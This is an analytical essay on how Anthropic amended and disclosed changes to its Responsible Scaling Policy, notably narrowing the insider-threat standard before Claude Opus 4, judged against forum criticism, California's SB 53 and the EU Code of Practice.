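Ryan Greenblatt objected to both the content and the timing of the insider change. He wrote in May 2025 in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2024), a running thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" is not how safety policies should work.

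Owen Cotton-Barratt, another user of the forum, replied three days later. He was not sure that he disagreed, but he argued the other side. Companies do not understand the risks long in advance, he wrote. If they did, they would have no good reason to lower a standard at the last moment. Instead, they learn more as the moment approaches, and may conclude that a lower standard is enough. Under voluntary policies, each company follows its own judgement, so some late weakening would occur even if every company judged without bias.

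He accepted that biased judgement would produce the same pattern and that outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart. He saw this as a major reason to prefer alternatives to voluntary policies. But he did not think people should treat voluntary policies as if they were binding, partly because this might delay the move to rules that actually are binding.

Greenblatt answered that much of the value of a published policy is that people can comment on it in advance and press for improvements, and that a late change may leave them no time to understand it and respond. He proposed a norm, rather than a ban, under which people would regard weakening a policy late as somewhat bad by default, especially if the company gave no satisfactory explanation. He noted that Anthropic had not explained why it made this change so late.

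Cotton-Barratt's argument depends on Anthropic having learned something, but Anthropic cited no new evidence in the changelog. It could have made both its arguments, about jailbreaks and about sabotage by AI systems, when it wrote the old footnote in October 2024. Perhaps it learned how burdensome the old standard was when it tried to build the controls. That would be a good example of late learning, but it would also mean the published reasons were incomplete.

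If a company revises its standards because it has learned more, it should also raise them about as often as it lowers them, unless the original standards were systematically too strict. A single reduction just before a rule takes effect is too little evidence to show whether bias or learning explains the change. A series of such reductions would be much harder to explain as learning.

By the end of the exchange, Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic to Greenblatt's view. He suggested that companies explain what their safety policies are for and how they will change them, perhaps with a period for public comment before a change takes effect. He thought even a short period could help.

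If Anthropic had published the insider change on 14 May and allowed 14 days for comments, the change would have taken effect on 28 May, six days after the release of Claude Opus 4. The company would have had to postpone the release or protect the model under the old standard until then. It could have avoided both by proposing the change with the March amendment, 52 days before the release. In fact, Greenblatt's criticism appeared the day after the release, too late for Anthropic to act on it beforehand.

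Cotton-Barratt also considered the objection that a policy is pointless if the company can change it at any time. He agreed that voluntary policies provide less assurance than people usually think, but still valued them for showing how a company currently thinks about the trade-offs. On that view, most of a policy's value depends on accurate disclosure, and calling a possibly large change "minor" does more damage than its late timing.

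Greenblatt credited Anthropic for its updates page, which explains changes and makes them easy to see, and he used the page's redline to direct readers to the wording he was criticising. He also thought that most other AI companies had worse safety policies. The word "quietly" is a little harsh for a change that Anthropic published with a dated notice, a marked-up copy and reasons.

Publication helps only if somebody examines what the company publishes. Greenblatt found this sort of criticism time-consuming and burdensome, so he had kept some specific concerns about AI companies to himself, and he suspected that others had done the same. A lack of public objections to an amendment is therefore weak evidence that it is harmless.

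### The claim of a pattern

In December 2025, Mikhail Samin, a critic who urges Anthropic's staff to press for stronger governance, argued that the company had quietly weakened its policy over time. He gave three examples:

- In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training. It later removed the promise.
- It removed the promise to define the next level's tests.
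- It narrowed the insider standard a week before releasing Claude Opus 4.

The first example is the strongest evidence of poor disclosure. Anthropic did not mention the financial promise in its changelog entries for versions 2.0 through 2.2. Version 2.2 still commits the company to develop procedures for pausing training and to warn internal stakeholders that pauses may happen, but these steps do not ensure that it could afford a pause.

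Samin is also right that Anthropic did not announce the second change in October 2024. The insider change fits the pattern he describes less well because Anthropic announced it, and Samin himself criticised it as "last-minute".

His examples are therefore better evidence that Anthropic repeatedly weakened its promises than that it became more secretive. Anthropic omitted two losses from the changelog in October 2024, acknowledged one of them there in March 2025, and announced the May change both on the page and in the changelog. His list also covers only promises that became weaker. A fair history would include Anthropic's addition of CBRN-4 and its increase in the minimum security for AI R&D-5 during the same period.

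### Version 2.2 under California's SB 53

The California Legislature has since made some of these disclosure practices mandatory. Its *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025, about four and a half months after version 2.2 took effect. The law did not apply to that amendment, but it is a useful standard for judging it.

The law requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. If a developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification "clearly and conspicuously" within 30 days. The law does not define "material", but in ordinary legal usage a change is material if a reasonable person would consider it important.

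By that measure, the insider change was probably material. A framework must address ten subjects, including how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". Anthropic changed which internal parties it had to be able to stop, and this may have decided whether it met its own standard. The company could reply that the change covered few people and left its actual controls unchanged, but to be convincing it would need to publish the number of people and describe the controls.

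Anthropic would probably have passed the test anyway. It published the new text and gave reasons, and the law sets no standard for how good the reasons must be. It also summarised the change on its website and told readers where to find the details, which seems adequate, though a critic could argue that a few lines on the last page of a PDF are not conspicuous.

The law is more lenient than Anthropic's own rule on when changes must be published. Anthropic had promised to publish changes before they took effect, whereas the law's thirty days, counted from 14 May, would have run until 13 June, three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4. The law is stricter about explaining changes, because it requires reasons for material ones and Anthropic's rule requires only a record of the differences. The unexplained removal of the financial promise in October 2024 would have violated the law if it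 counted as material.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a developer's management of it, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Calling the change "minor" would probably not violate this rule, since Anthropic described the change in the same sentence and could defend the word as an opinion.

The duty to comply with the framework may matter more than the duty to explain changes. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties if a large developer breaks its own framework, so a breach of the kind Greenblatt suspected could have legal consequences today. This gives outsiders more protection, but the threat of penalties also gives companies a reason to make narrower or vaguer promises. The law also lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification.

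### Version 2.2 under the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published in July, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The obligations it covers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them starts a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Claude Opus 4 came out about ten weeks before the obligations took effect.

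| What a signatory must do | How the May 2025 amendment compares |
|---|---|
| Confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market | The deadline would have been 8 May, six days before version 2.2 took effect |
| Include a changelog that explains how and why, with a version number and date | Anthropic did this, but omitted the new definition of "sophisticated" |
| Give the EU's AI Office the updated framework within five business days of confirming it | The deadline would have been 21 May, the day before the release |

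The deadlines in the table are based on the assumption that Anthropic confirmed version 2.2 on the day it took effect. It is also unclear whether the two-week rule covers updates. The rule appears in the measure on creating a framework, while the separate measure on updating one sets no two-week interval. On a narrow reading, Anthropic would have met the deadline with its March version and could have amended it at any time. But signatories are supposed to interpret the Code's measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce serious risks, and a two-week rule would achieve little if a company could confirm one framework and replace it before the release.

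A strict reading would have a drawback too, because it would discourage a company from strengthening its framework shortly before a release. The Code could have avoided this by applying the deadline only to changes that weaken protection.

The changelog duty applies to "any update", whether or not the change is material. This is an advantage over the Californian law, because a company cannot omit its reasons for a change by calling the change minor. Anthropic's omissions from the March 2025 changelog would be harder to defend under this rule than the May entry.

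The Code also sets out what signatories must do about insiders. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased model weights. These are largely the people whom Anthropic put out of scope in May 2025. Signatories must also:

- limit how many people can reach the weights except through a hardened interface, one that restricts what they can copy;
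- train staff to recognise and report insider threats;
- test the integrity of personnel periodically, to check that the insider measures work.

A company that signed the Code could not leave these people out of its security programme. It could still exclude them from a standard like ASL-3, because the Code requires particular measures rather than high protection against every insider. Anthropic might meet many of the requirements through its ordinary insider risk programme without changing the footnote.

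The Code allows substitutes for the listed measures, but a signatory must justify them to the AI Office. In a report on each model, the signatory must describe its security goal, explain how its measures achieve that goal and compare them with guidance such as RAND's report on securing model weights. The AI Office could therefore examine an exclusion like the one in version 2.2 in much more detail than the public can. The public would still depend on what the company or the office chose to publish.

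### How Anthropic announced the 2026 revisions

Anthropic's disclosures improved in some ways in 2026, but its short notices still tend to report additions more clearly than losses.

Anthropic called version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" and linked to a separate explanation of its reasons, a much fuller disclosure than either 2025 amendment received. It did not list a redline, though one would have been of little use for a rewritten document. The employee who led the rewrite publicly accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its policy bound it to pause unilaterally. That employee had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the internal argument was probably already under way when Anthropic issued the 2025 amendments.

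On its updates page, Anthropic mentioned only the new roadmaps and risk reports when describing the contents of version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic had previously presented some of its recommendations for the whole industry as its own commitments. Readers had to follow the link to learn about that change.

All four later revisions came with redlines. Thirty-seven days after the rewrite, Anthropic made the first of these revisions, version 3.1, partly because readers had found unclear wording. Anthropic described the competing interpretations of its research threshold, said which one it meant and disclosed that it had also made smaller edits elsewhere. This process was close to what Cotton-Barratt had suggested, except that readers commented after the policy took effect.

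In its July notice for version 3.4, Anthropic said it would stop sharing full risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance and would share them with at least 200 employees instead. But it described the new research threshold only as one that would "better track the threat model of concern", the same phrase it had used in May for the weapons threshold. From the notices alone, readers could not tell whether Anthropic had made either threshold easier or harder to cross.
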